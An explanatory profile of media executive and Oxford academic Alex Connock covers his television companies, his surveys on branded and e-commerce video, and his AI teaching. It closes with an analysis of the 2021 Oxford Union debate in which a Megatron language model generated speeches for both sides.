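# Alex Connock: from television production to Oxford's Saïd Business School

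## His career in television, to 2017

Alex Connock is a British television executive turned academic. He is Senior Fellow in Management Practice at the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School, and he teaches and writes about the media business and artificial intelligence. Before that he founded the production company Ten Alps with the musician Bob Geldof and led it until 2011. He then ran Shine North (later Endemol Shine North) in Manchester and, from 2017, his own small digital production company, Missile.

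Connock studied at St John's College, Oxford, then took a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University in New York and an MBA at INSEAD, the French business school. His doctoral thesis, *Optimising Video for E-Commerce* (Connock, 2018), gives his Oxford subject as politics and economics. The Reuters Institute's *Alex Connock*, a biography from his years at Shine, gives it as philosophy, politics and economics (PPE). Both can be true, since PPE students may drop one of the three subjects after their first year. His Oxford staff page, Saïd Business School's *Alex Connock*, also lists work for the BBC, ITV and *People* magazine in New York.

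### Planet 24 and a company bought for £1

Connock's later career grew out of a middle-management job at Planet 24, a production company independent of the broadcasters it made programmes for. Geldof owned it with Charlie Parsons and Waheed Alli, and it made two of Channel 4's best-known shows of the 1990s, The Word and The Big Breakfast. In *Alex Connock*, a 2006 interview with Growth Business, Connock remembered The Big Breakfast as a "boot camp", with a 3am start and the presenter Chris Evans shouting at the staff.

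In 1999 Carlton Communications, which owned the ITV broadcasters Carlton and Central, bought Planet 24 for about £15 million. According to The Independent's *Geldof and friends split pounds 15m by selling off Planet 24*, the price was based on the Big Breakfast contract, worth perhaps £20 million a year. Connock was not on Carlton's list of employees to keep. Carlton also did not want the radio division, whose only programme was Sunday Service for BBC Radio 5. Geldof and a colleague, Des Shaw, persuaded Connock to buy the division and start a company with them. He paid £1 for the division, and told Growth Business that he would otherwise have been out of a job.

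They named the new firm Ten Alps, which is nearly "Planet" spelled backwards. Nitil Patel, another Planet 24 executive, joined as finance director. The firm started in the corridor of someone else's office on a Docklands industrial estate, then moved to a room above a betting shop in Battersea.

Connock's biographies at Saïd Business School and the Reuters Institute date all this from 1998, which is a year too early. The Companies House register entry, *Company Overview for ZINC TELEVISION REGIONS LIMITED (02888301)*, shows that Planet 24 (Radio) Limited changed its name to 10 Alps Broadcasting Limited on 21 April 1999, and Ten Alps later gave 1999 as its founding year.

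Two years later, the company gained a stock market listing through a reverse takeover. This lets a private company reach the market without floating its own shares. A listed company buys it, paying largely in new shares, and issues so many that the private company's people end up in charge. The buyer was Osprey Communications, an advertising group on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. The Irish Times' *Geldof firm to be quoted on London exchange* reported that Osprey would buy Geldof and Connock's firm, raise £3.45 million and take the name Ten Alps Communications, with a value of about £9 million. Connock became chief executive, and Brian Walden, a former Labour MP and political broadcaster, became chairman. Osprey's shares fell from 1.75p to 1.5p on the news, which The Independent's *Geldof brings his company to the City* attributed to the new managers' lack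 of experience.

### Factual programmes and Teachers' TV

At first the listed company was as much an advertising and events business as a television one. Ten Alps' *Final Results* (2002) list Microsoft, Sony, EMI and the BBC among more than 60 clients, and report a turnover of £10.4 million. Walden told shareholders that the biggest brands were looking for ways to get their message across through television, radio and events, and that Ten Alps was aiming at this work. Some of it would now be called branded content, which means programmes or videos, other than ordinary adverts, that feature or promote the company paying for them. Connock repeatedly returned to branded content, first as a producer and later as a researcher.

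Television soon outgrew Ten Alps' other businesses, mostly because the group bought production companies. Connock thought this a sensible way to expand, since a profitable business brings its own cash and expertise. The purchases included 3BM, Blakeway, Hart Davies and Brook Lapping, which made political documentaries. According to Ten Alps' *Final Results* (2005), the group delivered more than 50 television programmes in the year to March 2005 and doubled its revenue to £34.75 million, but its pre-tax profit was only £628,000.

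Its productions that year were mostly serious. Brook Lapping was making Elusive Peace, a three-part series on Israel and the Palestinians for BBC Two and the American network PBS, and The Flight That Fought Back, a dramatised account for Discovery of the hijacked 9/11 plane that crashed in Pennsylvania. Blakeway had a history of the twentieth century with Niall Ferguson for Channel 4. The company's other programmes included Geldof in Africa for BBC One and a lighter one, Manchester United's Top 50 Goals, for Sky One. It also co-produced Julian Worricker's Sunday programme on BBC Radio 5 Live. Despite Geldof's fame, projects he presented brought in under 1.5% of turnover between 2003 and 2005.

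The Teachers' TV contract changed the company's scale and its ideas. The Department for Education and Skills funded the channel, which showed training and classroom programmes for school staff. Ten Alps described it as the first television channel the British government had funded. Brook Lapping held 70% of the consortium that won the contract in 2003, ITV held 20%, and the Institute of Education, part of the University of London, held 10%. The channel launched in February 2005 with editorial independence from the government. It broadcast 24 hours a day on satellite and cable, and teachers could download almost all of its programmes from its website.

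Connock told Raymond Snoddy, in the 2006 newspaper profile *Bob Geldof*, that the project had begun as a television station with a website and had become "a website and a television station that work together". The channel's governors calculated that each programme cost £2.70 per viewer, compared with £300 a day to take a teacher out of the classroom for training. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a programme is much shorter than a training day. Snoddy put the budget at about £15 million a year. By Connock's own count, the project had produced some 3,500 videos by the end.

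### The bet on internet television

Geldof and Connock concluded from Teachers' TV that the internet could also carry channels for nurses, the police or caravan owners, audiences far too small to interest a broadcaster. Specialist magazines already had those audiences and the advertisers who wanted to reach them. A television producer that owned such magazines could therefore make the programmes, put them online and sell the advertising itself, without needing a commissioning editor's approval.

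Connock told Growth Business, "Media is now a collision of jellies." He said magazine publishing and television production had once been separate but were now mixing. He wanted Ten Alps to become the factual television equivalent of EMAP, a large magazine publisher. He also described "database TV", programmes that people could search as they searched Google, so someone who wanted a show about nursing at three in the morning could find it and watch it immediately.

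On 31 March 2006 the company acted on the idea by buying McMillan-Scott, a Macclesfield publisher, for up to £12.25 million. According to Ten Alps' *Acquisition* (2006), McMillan-Scott had about 250 staff and handled more than 300 publications for bodies such as the Nursing and Midwifery Council, the Caravan Club and the CBI, the employers' organisation. It had placed some 47,000 adverts in its last financial year. Ten Alps expected part of this kind of publishing to move online, and on to internet video, within five years.

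This forecast of how people would watch has held up well, but it was a weaker reason to buy McMillan-Scott. Most of the publisher's work was in print. It owned only about 25 of its titles and produced the rest for clients, who could in principle take them elsewhere. Ten Alps was paying up to twelve times the publisher's average underlying operating profit of about £1 million a year, a premium that made sense only if the internet channels followed.

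In 2005 Connock had told shareholders that the company had made no significant borrowings since its launch. For the McMillan-Scott purchase, however, Bank of Scotland provided up to £13.62 million in loans and guarantees, and investors put in another £4.55 million by buying new shares at 65p each, according to the deal's announcement. This contradicts Connock's statement in the Growth Business interview that the company had paid for all its acquisitions out of its own cash and shares, with no extra investment.

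In 2007 Ten Alps bought Mongoose Media, which sold advertising space, for up to £3.4 million. According to Growth Business' *Geldof buys advertising sales business*, it was the group's fourteenth takeover since 2001. Two more documentary makers, Films of Record and the Belfast company Below the Radar, had joined by 2009. The group also gradually added internet channels, including Kent TV, a local service, and Newton TV, which covered science, and planned an online training channel for accountants. In the year to March 2010 it had revenue of £66.1 million and a pre-tax profit of £3.2 million. Nearly two-thirds of the revenue came from publishing, advertising sales and related services to business, rather than television.

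### The losses of 2010–11

In October 2010 the government cancelled Teachers' TV in its spending review. The contract ran until 2013 but had a six-month break clause. The Drum's *Ten Alps loses £10m-a-year Teachers TV contract* (2010) quoted Connock as saying that the news "came out of the blue", in a letter the night before. He added that the company had drawn up a business plan for such a cancellation but had no hint that it was coming. By then the service had moved from broadcast to broadband and, according to Advanced Television's *Bell tolls for Teachers TV* (2010), had 400,000 registered users.

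The year's accounts were dreadful. Ten Alps' *Preliminary Results and Board Change* (2011) reported revenue down 21%, to £51.9 million, and a pre-tax loss of £22.6 million. It would be natural to blame the lost contract, and the timing rules most of that out. Teachers' TV ended on 29 April 2011, four weeks after the financial year closed, so the channel was still earning for the whole of it. The figures for the two halves of the business point elsewhere. (EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of what the operations themselves earn.)

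| £ million, years to 31 March | Business publishing and media services | Television and education |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2010 | 42.4 | 23.9 |
| Revenue, 2011 | 31.0 | 20.9 |
| EBITDA, 2010 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| EBITDA, 2011 | −4.1 | 1.3 |
| Impairment, 2011 | 13.3 | 1.1 |

The impairment in the last row makes up most of the loss. When a company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference on its balance sheet as goodwill. If it later stops expecting the purchase to earn enough to justify that figure, it must write the goodwill down and count the reduction as a loss, although no cash leaves the business. Ten Alps wrote off £10.8 million of goodwill at the half-year and £3.6 million more by March, £14.4 million in all. Connock said in Ten Alps' *Interim Results* (2010) that the first write-down was "mostly on acquired publishing assets". Ten Alps' *Audited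 Preliminary Results* (2012) show that television accounted for £1.12 million of the total, which leaves about £13.3 million for the business-to-business arm that Ten Alps had built up from McMillan-Scott. Five years after buying McMillan-Scott, Ten Alps had concluded that its publishing businesses were worth far less than it had paid.

Even without the impairment, the group would have lost about £8 million. Its publishing business had depended on advertising from the public sector, the construction trade and small firms, all of which were cutting back. The company also chose to close weak titles and its public sector events business, and to stop selling print and online adverts as a bundle, which it thought was holding down its prices. Ending the bundle conflicted with the idea of a collision of jellies, because it separated print from the internet again, at least in sales. The closures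 and the end of the bundle alone reduced profit by £3.2 million.

Public spending cuts therefore hurt the company immediately through advertising and a little later through Teachers' TV. Losing Teachers' TV mattered more than the table suggests. When Ten Alps restated its 2011 figures without the units it had since closed, including Teachers' TV, the television division's EBITDA was £120,000 before head-office costs. The documentaries won prizes and good reviews, but the government contract had earned most of the division's money.

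In January 2011 the company sold 58.75 million new shares at 8p, issued £1.5 million in loan notes and cut its bank debt from £11.95 million to £6.95 million. Peter Bertram became chairman. The group also split into two operating units, one for television and education and the other for business publishing, separating operations that the 2006 purchase was meant to combine. Connock and Patel took charge of the television and education unit and relaunched the Teachers' TV material as a commercial service called SchoolsWorld TV.

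Connock left Ten Alps in July 2011. The company announced his departure together with its annual loss, and said he was leaving by mutual agreement. It described him then as chief executive of the television and education business, but in the next year's results as chief executive of Ten Alps as a whole. The group later became Zinc Media, and the radio company he bought for £1 is still part of it, as Zinc Television Regions Limited.

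### Shine North, LADbible and Missile

In April 2012 Connock joined the British operation of Shine, an international production group, as director of new business. World Screen's *Shine UK Names Director of New Business* described the post as newly created and his job as finding opportunities for six production companies. He also became managing director of Shine North, at MediaCityUK in Salford, and stayed on when it became Endemol Shine North.

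It is less clear when he took over Shine North. His thesis and his Oxford page both give 2012 to 2017. Prolific North's *Alex Connock leaves Endemol Shine North* says he joined the group in 2012 and became managing director "a year later", but also that he held the post for five years. The 2012 reports of his appointment mention only the new business job, so he probably took over Shine North in 2013, and the longer span seems to cover his whole time with the group.

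Shine North made programmes for the BBC, Channel 4, Discovery and National Geographic, and did more work for advertisers than Connock's earlier companies had. From 2013 to 2015 it worked on World Class, a television series that the drinks company Diageo paid for to promote its premium spirits. In 2016 it made a Hotpoint campaign for the online retailer AO.com, edited differently for television and social media, and a film for the soft drink Purdey's that spread mainly through Facebook. In such work, Connock describes himself as a manager, executive producer or consultant, not a hands-on director, and calls his part in each project substantial but "always partial".

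He also worked as head of video at LADbible, a publisher of short videos for social media, where he helped to commission a film for the cider brand Magners. Sources disagree on how long he was there. Prolific North's report of his departure from Endemol Shine North gives a year, while its later article, *Former Endemol Shine North MD Alex Connock launches new company*, gives seven months. Connock writes in his thesis that Endemol Shine, still his employer, sub-contracted him to LADbible in the summer of 2016. His account deserves the most weight because it is the most specific and the only one that explains the arrangement. It could also fit with seven months if he started that summer, but it is harder to reconcile with a year.

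Connock left Endemol Shine North in September 2017, and Rick Murray, the creative director, succeeded him. Missile Limited was trading almost at once from friends' premises in Manchester and London. It made branded content, documentary material for American streaming services and e-commerce video, which lets viewers buy the products shown directly from the video. Connock helped an early client, the Manchester online retailer The Hut Group, to plan videos selling its MyProtein brand in several countries. He told Prolific North that "digital-first is the new mainstream", and that even five years earlier anyone starting such a company would have aimed it at conventional broadcasters. By then he was also working on his doctorate, which was about e-commerce video.

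The economics were very different from those of Ten Alps, which in 2005 put the average budget of a network television documentary at about £160,000 an hour. In *Alex Connock, Hallé NED* (2018), an interview with the board recruiter Nurole, Connock said that a company making a hundred e-commerce videos could produce them for as little as £300 each, and that the test of a commercial video was whether it sold more stuff.

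## Research on branded and shopping video

Connock's academic research grew out of a problem in his day job at Shine. A company that pays for a programme wants to appear in it, but a producer who features it too much may lose the audience. Connock and Sian Kevill, his equal co-author, asked viewers how much sponsor involvement they would accept, and examined whether those in places with looser branding rules would accept more. Their report, *Ask the Audience* (2013), was written for the Reuters Institute, Oxford University's research centre on journalism.

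The Reuters Institute published the report without peer review. Shine, a producer that stood to gain from looser rules, worked with the company Make World Media and the pollster Ipsos MORI on the survey of whether viewers would mind such rules.

### How far viewers would go

The survey used a "laddering" exercise with 500 television viewers in each of the UK, the US and Hong Kong. They read the outline of an invented programme and rated how likely they were to watch it. Those who were interested then learned about a company's growing role in the programme, and answered again after each step.

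One of the invented shows was A Nice British Adventure, a travel programme with a much-loved narrator. The sponsor's role grows in stages. At first a company helps to pay for the programme, and then the company turns out to be a car maker. Later, the presenters name the cars they are driving and praise the sponsor's in particular. In the last stage, the car maker has the final say over everything in the programme.

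| Interested viewers who would still watch | UK | US | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car maker pays for the programme | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Just before it gains editorial control | 77% | 81% | 87% |
| It has the final say over the content | 61% | 64% | 84% |

(Connock gives the top and bottom rows and the size of the last drop. The middle figures for the UK and Hong Kong follow by addition.)

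Connock uses the term "cliff edge" for the point beyond which more branding puts viewers off, and there does seem to be one in Britain and America. In each country the programme lost 11 points over the earlier steps and another 16 or 17 at the last step alone. But most people put up with presenters praising the sponsor's cars, and the big drop came when the sponsor took control of the programme. Viewers can't see that on screen, and the respondents knew about it only from the survey. So the result is better evidence about editorial independence than about how often a logo can appear.

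Connock argues that any branded programme has a specific point at which the audience's appreciation drops, but the Hong Kong findings are harder to reconcile with this claim. Ipsos MediaCT's *Advertiser Funded Programming* (2014), the pollster's own account of the survey, reported no step at which Hong Kong viewers began to leave in larger numbers.

The choice of company mattered at least as much as its influence. Between eight and nine in ten interested viewers, in all three places, would accept a cookery programme funded by a supermarket or a fashion show funded by a clothing chain. But according to Ipsos MediaCT, mentioning that an oil company was funding a surfing series drove away a third of potential British and American viewers. Connock reports that 72% of the British ones would still watch with the oil company in full control, which is hard to reconcile with that loss. He says the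 figure fell to 41% if the company had a record of environmental damage.

The survey also found only a weak link between a country's rules and its viewers' tolerance. Two-thirds of British respondents said they had never refused to watch a programme because a company was involved, compared with 54% in each of the other two places. That could mean that the British are more relaxed about branding or, as Connock points out, that strict rules had given them less of it to refuse. The Reuters Institute went further, concluding that audiences would tolerate far more advertiser involvement than British regulators allowed.

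The main weakness of this research is that people responded to descriptions of programmes instead of watching them. Connock concedes that they might have reacted differently to real ones. Respondents had to imagine both the show and the effect of the branding, without the ordinary adverts that would surround it. His doctoral thesis also defines the cliff edge as the point where more branding starts to reduce sales, but the survey covered only viewing.

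### Testing films that sell

Connock's second survey was about e-commerce video, and he had real films made for it. In e-commerce video, a button inside or beside the player adds an item to the viewer's basket or leads to a page where they can pay for it. With an ordinary advert, viewers have to remember the product until they next go shopping.

Endemol Shine, by then his employer, paid for the study through its branded content team in Amsterdam. Connock managed it, oversaw the filming and wrote the questionnaire with Ipsos. They tested 29 films in eight sets. The films in each set sold the same sort of thing but differed in, for example, length or style. Each panel of 100 people saw one version, then said whether they would have watched it all and whether they would have clicked to buy.

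The number of participants is slightly uncertain. Prolific North's *Major study on what kind of video content drives ecommerce sales* gives 2,800 people in 28 groups. Connock mostly uses the same total but once writes 2,900, which would be correct if each of the 29 films had its own panel of 100.

A 15-second film for the sports retailer Kitbag persuaded more people to buy than either of two longer ones, although viewers found it less informative and less entertaining. Nearly a fifth said they wouldn't watch the 90-second version because it was too long. In its own test, however, the video-editing company Animoto had found that longer videos got more engagement. Connock suggests that both results may be right, with longer videos better at holding people's interest and shorter ones better at selling.

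The result on price looks useful to retailers but is less reliable. An advert for AO.com did best when it left out the price, and Connock told Prolific North that including the price made people less likely to buy. But the survey had asked whether people would click to buy "assuming the price was acceptable to you", so those who had seen no price could imagine one they liked, while those who had seen the price might object to it.

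The survey compared nine video treatments of one jewellery brand, and the customer review came last on every measure. This surprised Connock, since many in the trade thought reviews were the most persuasive kind of video. Only 38% of the review's viewers would have taken any further step, such as searching the retailer's products, against 58% for a silent film of the jewellery and 52% for branded content. The reviewer may have been part of the problem, as 22% said their first impression was not positive. But a review also failed in a separate comparison with a presenter and an animation, so the finding does not depend on one film.

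The survey also found that silent films often did better than films with sound, and that films selling several products did better than films selling one. The percentages given for both results can be used to check whether they could be due to chance.

Take the number of products first. A film for the fashion brand Ted Baker showed ten items, and 23% of its viewers said they would click to buy. A version with one item got 15%. Assume that 100 different people saw each film, that all of them answered, and that the panels behaved like random samples. (Connock gives 100 as the size of the panels, but no count of answers to each question.) Then 38 people out of 200 said yes, or 19%. If the number of products really made no difference, the typical gap between two such panels would be

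√(0.19 × 0.81 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points. The usual rule is to want a gap about twice that size, here 11 points, before ruling out chance. The actual gap was 8 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 15% of the time. With some 185 viewers per film instead of 100, the same gap would have just passed.

For sound, the films were two versions of an advert for the supermarket Iceland. The silent one scored 69% and the one with sound 49%. The combined share is 59%, so the typical chance gap is

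√(0.59 × 0.41 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.070,

or 7 points, and the bar is about 14. A gap of 20 points clears it easily. Chance would produce one that large only about once in 250 tries, which is still impressive in a study that made dozens of comparisons. It doesn't follow that silence sells everything, because this was one advert for frozen food.

A second test, again with Iceland films, also favoured showing several products, so the evidence for doing so is a little stronger than the Ted Baker figures suggest. The finding is promising but not yet firm enough to treat as a general rule.

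Connock gathers the results into a table of "e-commerce video content rules", but very little evidence supports some of them. For example, he advises retailers to show long videos to first-time visitors and short videos to returning ones, although the survey, as he describes it, never compared the two groups.

Connock openly acknowledges the largest difference between the survey and real shopping, which is that people said what they would do but didn't buy anything. He writes that the next step should be A/B tests on real shopping sites. An A/B test shows comparable audiences different versions of something to see which does better, in this case by actual sales.

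### The Salford doctorate

Connock used both surveys for a PhD by publication, which he submitted to the University of Salford in August 2018. For this kind of doctorate a university examines work that the candidate has already published, together with a critical commentary on it. Connock organised his commentary around three questions:

- What makes a branded video succeed?
- Is there a cliff edge, after which more prominent branding reduces sales?
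- What kinds of video work best for e-commerce?

The commentary covers six pieces of work, which he calls outputs. Two are the surveys, and the other four are commercial projects: the Hotpoint adverts for AO.com, the Purdey's film, the Magners films he helped to commission at LADbible, and the MyProtein videos he worked on through Missile. "Publication" here therefore includes adverts on Facebook.

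Connock claims much more credit for the surveys than for the adverts. He was an equal author of the first survey and ran the second from start to finish, and he says the two make up most of the work under review. For the Purdey's advert, he helped to choose the director and saw the production through, but an advertising agency devised and scripted the film. For Magners, he helped to pick the producers, set the level of branding and comment on the edits.

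The adverts are most useful as illustrations. In the Purdey's film, the actor Idris Elba asks members of the public what they want to be when they grow up. Nobody drinks any Purdey's, and the bottles stay mostly in the background. The film drew more than 30 million views. The first Magners film, about a former gang member who set up a street gym in Brixton, had even less branding and drew 2.6 million views, on a channel where a hit would get over 30 million. Connock takes both results as support for light branding.

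Neither film had a heavily branded version for comparison, and Idris Elba's presence in the Purdey's film may have affected the response to it. Connock acknowledges these limitations and proposes re-editing the Purdey's film with more branding, or without Elba, and testing the versions against each other.

The Hotpoint and MyProtein projects are more about making different versions cheaply. The Hotpoint team made two adverts from one shoot, one for television told by parents and one for social media told from the children's point of view. Over two days in December 2017, the MyProtein team filmed seven fitness influencers from several countries and made more than 200 videos, most of them for Instagram and similar sites. The videos were all under 30 seconds and came in several shapes and languages. Once a company has paid for the studio, crew and flights, each extra video costs very little.

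### From nine edits to thousands

Connock was already describing this kind of video to a general audience before he finished the doctorate. In The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, Connock (2018) argued that e-commerce video threatened retailers, advertising agencies and commercial television all at once. He wrote that about 29% of people in his Ipsos survey had bought something because of it. (The survey had asked whether they could recall buying *through* a video advert, which is a weaker claim.)

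The article came out in February 2018 and mentions AI only once, in a sentence about start-ups such as Octi that were using it to edit video. *How video conquered the web and is destroying retail* (2018), the University of Salford's news item about the article, came out the next day. It quotes Connock at length and does not mention AI.

Six months later he gave the subject its own section at the end of the thesis's postscript on the future of e-commerce video. The section is his earliest known discussion of AI in any depth. He explains what the software would do and why advertisers would want it, and gives an example.

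Connock's argument starts with cost. A television advert is expensive to produce, clear with regulators and broadcast, so an advertiser usually makes only one. Online, Facebook could already show two edits of the same video to closely matched audiences and report which did better, but people still had to make the edits, which limited how many could be tested. His own jewellery test used nine. He writes that AI could now generate thousands from a simple set of pictures and other material, and that companies could test them all at the same time.

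His example is a pizza company. A London agency first used image recognition software to study pizza pictures across the market and learn which colours and subjects, such as meat, slices or packaging, got the best response from customers. It then gave its software the client's logo in six colour schemes and a range of food photographs, and within minutes the software had produced thousands of adverts. Six logos, 30 photographs and ten slogans, for example, make 1,800 combinations.

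Producing many versions was one change. Another, according to Rob Lawrence, an advertising executive whom Connock interviewed, was that a machine could now learn what people respond to, quickly and on a large scale, and adjust itself. Companies had long been able to show different adverts to different people, he said.

The evidence that this worked was thin. Connock's source for the pizza campaign was a presentation by the agency, which had a service to sell. The agency reported that the software's adverts cost less per thousand impressions than the human-made version, but that figure measures only the cost of showing an advert, not its effect on orders.

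Connock also doesn't mention the same statistical problem that affects his Ted Baker result. If a company compares a thousand equally good adverts with its existing one, about 50 will look better or worse by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing thousands of versions therefore requires an enormous audience or a second round of tests for the winners. A large retailer might be able to do this on its website, but a panel of 100 people would be too small.

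Connock thought automated testing and personalised versions were one or two years away. He did not expect them to replace video makers, because a company can only test what someone has already made, so "there will always be a role for creativity". In the pizza campaign, the software needed the client's logo and photographs to start from.

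## Academic posts and the teaching of AI at Oxford

Connock held university posts while he worked in television. His Reuters Institute biography from his years at Shine lists him as a visiting fellow at Manchester Business School and an entrepreneur in residence at INSEAD. He was also visiting professor and creative director of digital innovation at Manchester Metropolitan University. Visiting posts like these are usually part-time.

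By the 2019–20 academic year, Connock was Fellow in Management Practice (Marketing) at Saïd Business School. His Oxford biography from that year, copied on the course-listing site Coursalytics as *Alex Connock*, lists a visiting professorship at Salford. He was also senior tutor on the creative entrepreneurship master's at the National Film and Television School.

In February 2020 he took a larger job at Salford, as Academic Lead for Creative and Digital Technologies. According to the University of Salford's *Dr Alex Connock returns to School of Arts and Media* (2020), he was to develop new courses and build links with Manchester's e-commerce companies. The university already had bachelor's and master's courses in digital video production and marketing, a field close to the subject of his doctorate. Connock said he had never really left, since he still visited the coffee shop a couple of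 times a week.

In January 2022 the University of Exeter introduced Connock as the new Professor of Practice in Media and Artificial Intelligence in its Business School. The announcement accompanied his essay *Every business is show business* (Connock, 2022). Two later biographies, Copenhagen TV Festival's *Dr Alex Connock* and the speaker agency Speakers Associates' *Alex Connock*, describe him as a professor of media and AI, omitting "of Practice". The omission matters because universities usually appoint professors of practice for their professional experience and other professors mainly for their research.

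His Oxford title, fellow in management practice, similarly refers to someone who mainly teaches, drawing on a career in business. The university expects full professors with research chairs to publish original research. Andrew Stephen, who ran the AI diploma with Connock, held a chair as L'Oréal Professor of Marketing and was also the school's associate dean of research. Connock's Oxford staff page lists books and book chapters but no journal articles, as one might expect in a practice post.

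He has since become a senior fellow, probably between June 2022 and early 2024. He is still a fellow in the by-lines of his articles from December 2021 and June 2022. Academic Speakers Bureau's profile *Alex Connock*, apparently written before his second textbook came out in early 2024, calls him a senior fellow.

Connock's fellowship is at the business school, not at an Oxford college. He is also a lecturer in management at St Hugh's College, where he teaches undergraduates about AI and general management. At Saïd he teaches marketing to undergraduates, MBA students and students on the Executive MBA, a version of the degree for working managers. He teaches another MBA course on the business of arts, culture and entertainment. According to Speakers Associates, he also teaches an Executive MBA module called AI for Executives. He now runs the Creative Business department at the film school.

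### The Diploma in AI for Business

Connock's best-known AI teaching was on the Diploma in AI for Business, a part-time postgraduate course that began in February 2021 with him and Stephen as academic directors. In its launch announcement, Saïd Business School said the course would teach non-technical professionals how companies create, choose, manage and govern AI systems. Connock said that everyone in business needed to be aware of AI, but that "there is a good deal of hype in the market".

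The University of Oxford's *PGDip in Artificial Intelligence for Business* (2023) describes a course in which students come to Oxford for four modules over a year: technological disruption, big data and machine learning, AI in practice, and strategic leadership. Between modules, they study for about five to eight hours a week. They complete coursework or exams for the first three modules and write a long assignment about their own organisation or industry for the last. Sessions in the first year covered automated stock trading in Singapore and the limits of facial recognition in American policing.

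The students are mostly mid-career. Saïd Business School's *Oxford Executive Diploma in Artificial Intelligence for Business* gives an average age of 42 for 2022–24, and an average class size of 60, with 30% women. Applicants typically need a good degree and at least five years' relevant work experience. The course drew about 70 applications a year for entry in 2021–23, so most applicants probably got a place.

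The course starting in February 2024 cost £30,890, and the fee has since risen to £33,900. At the earlier price, a class of 60 would bring in about £1.85 million before scholarships. The business school therefore had a commercial reason to publicise the course, and its report of the first AI debate ends with a contact for readers interested in joining.

Sources disagree about how long Connock ran the diploma. St Hugh's College's *Dr Alex Connock* gives 2021 to 2023, while Speakers Associates still lists him as co-director and is taking bookings for 2027. The college's dates are probably right, because its page is recent enough to include his 2025 book and his Oxford staff page does not list the diploma among his current teaching. The course continues, and Whatuni, a course-search site, lists the next start as March 2027.

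### "AI will never be ethical"

The business school ended the first year of the diploma with a debate for its own students at the Oxford Union, the student debating society. The motion was "This house believes that AI will never be ethical", and the organisers added speeches generated by a language model called Megatron. According to Silicon UK, someone read out the model's written arguments.

Fortune (2019) reported that an earlier AI system, IBM's Project Debater, had helped two human teams at the Cambridge Union argue over whether AI would do more harm than good. Project Debater collected and sorted existing arguments, then summarised them in a synthetic voice, whereas Megatron wrote new text.

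Connock and Stephen described the Oxford debate in an article for The Conversation, which The Next Web reprinted as *We invited an AI to debate its own ethics* (2021). The speech for the motion called AI a tool that people use for good and bad, and concluded that the only way to avoid an AI arms race was "to have no AI at all". The speech against it predicted an AI "better than the best human beings" and added, "I've seen it first hand." Another passage described the best future AI as a conscious one embedded in people's brains.

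The organisers also used Megatron for other motions that day. In the debate on whether leaders without technical expertise endanger their organisations, one speech recommended outsourcing AI work to experts, and the opposing speech told companies to develop their own AI strategy. Megatron also produced a speech arguing that data would become the most fought-over resource of the century, but no real case against. Its attempt to oppose the idea warned that someone would be able to see "everything about a person, everywhere they go".

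Connock and Stephen wrote that Megatron had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that "after such extensive research, it forms its own views". Saïd Business School went further in its report of the debate, describing the model as "programmed to form its own views", but neither description fits how a language model works.

### How a language model argues both sides

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so able to write. It works with words or parts of words, known as tokens. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole speech is therefore

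P(speech | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

where the bar means "given". Every factor depends on the prompt, so changing the prompt can change the whole speech. Take some invented numbers. After "I support the motion because AI is", a model might give "dangerous" a probability of 10% and "helpful" 1%. After "I oppose the motion because AI is", the two figures might swap. Since people have written at length on both sides of the question, a model trained on their work can continue either speech.

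This also explains the claim to have seen things "first hand". People often say this in speeches, so a model is likely to include it when generating one, even though the model had seen nothing.

A joke by Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, shows how far a prompt can lead a language model. Munroe asked OpenAI's GPT-3, as if it were Shakespeare, why it had added the cartoon ogre Shrek to its plays. GPT-3 replied, as Shakespeare, that Shrek's humour would lighten the darker scenes. *Nay, nay, I say! This cannot be* (O'Toole, 2022), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduced the exchange.

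A model could still have something like a view if it favoured the same side however people worded the question. A researcher could test this by asking a neutral question many times in different words and counting the answers. The Oxford organisers instead told the model which side to take, so the speeches are very weak evidence of any leaning of its own. Its failure to argue against the data motion is slightly better evidence, because the text went against the instruction. But weak models often fail to follow instructions, and another attempt might have followed them.

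Connock and Stephen also changed the meaning of one line by adding two words in square brackets, printing it as "We [the AIs] are not smart enough to make AI ethical." The business school's version has no brackets, and the sentence before it is about good and bad humans, so "we" more naturally means people.

The press took up the idea that the machine had opinions. Dawson (2021), in *An AI trained on Reddit has warned researchers*, reported that it "appeared the Megatron agreed" with the motion, and found the model's first speech more believable than its second. Felton (2021), in *An Advanced AI Gave An Unsettling Answer During A Debate With Humans*, repeated the line about the model's own views. Felton then contrasted its speech against the motion with what it had said when free to speak without instruction, although the organisers had assigned it a side both times.

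Wakefield, in *AI argues for and against itself in Oxford Union debate*, a report for the BBC, read "we" as humans. The report also misquoted the line about good and bad humans so that it no longer made sense, and the same misquotation appeared in Silicon UK. By the business school's account, the original article was republished from Australia to Sri Lanka and translated into Turkish, Hungarian and Finnish. The Independent ran it as well, under the by-line of Connock and Stephen (2021), in *We got an AI to debate itself, so what did it say?*

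Connock's other comments were more accurate. He called inviting Megatron "a fascinating but completely relevant gimmick", and said AI would be a "versatile, articulate, morally agnostic participant" in future debates. "Morally agnostic" fits a system that will argue whichever side it is told to. But the phrase closes the article in which he and Stephen credited the model with its own views, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The debate was useful as a teaching exercise because it showed executives that a fluent, confident argument from an AI system is not evidence that the system has reached a conclusion.

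### Who built Megatron, and what it read

The article credits Megatron to the chip maker Nvidia, "based on earlier work by Google". That is true of the Megatron family, but the model in the debate was probably Facebook's, since the business school called it "Megatron 11B" and Facebook had a model of that name.

According to NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, Nvidia's original model had 8.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fairseq's *Megatron-11b* describes a model with 11 billion parameters that used Nvidia's method of splitting a large model across several chips. Fairseq is Facebook's software for building language models, and its release log dates the 11-billion-parameter model to April 2020. Thompson's (2021) online guide to the Megatron models also names Facebook AI Research as that model's maker. But Thompson's general description of Megatron credits Nvidia and Google in almost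 the same words as the article, so Connock and Stephen may have taken their description from it.

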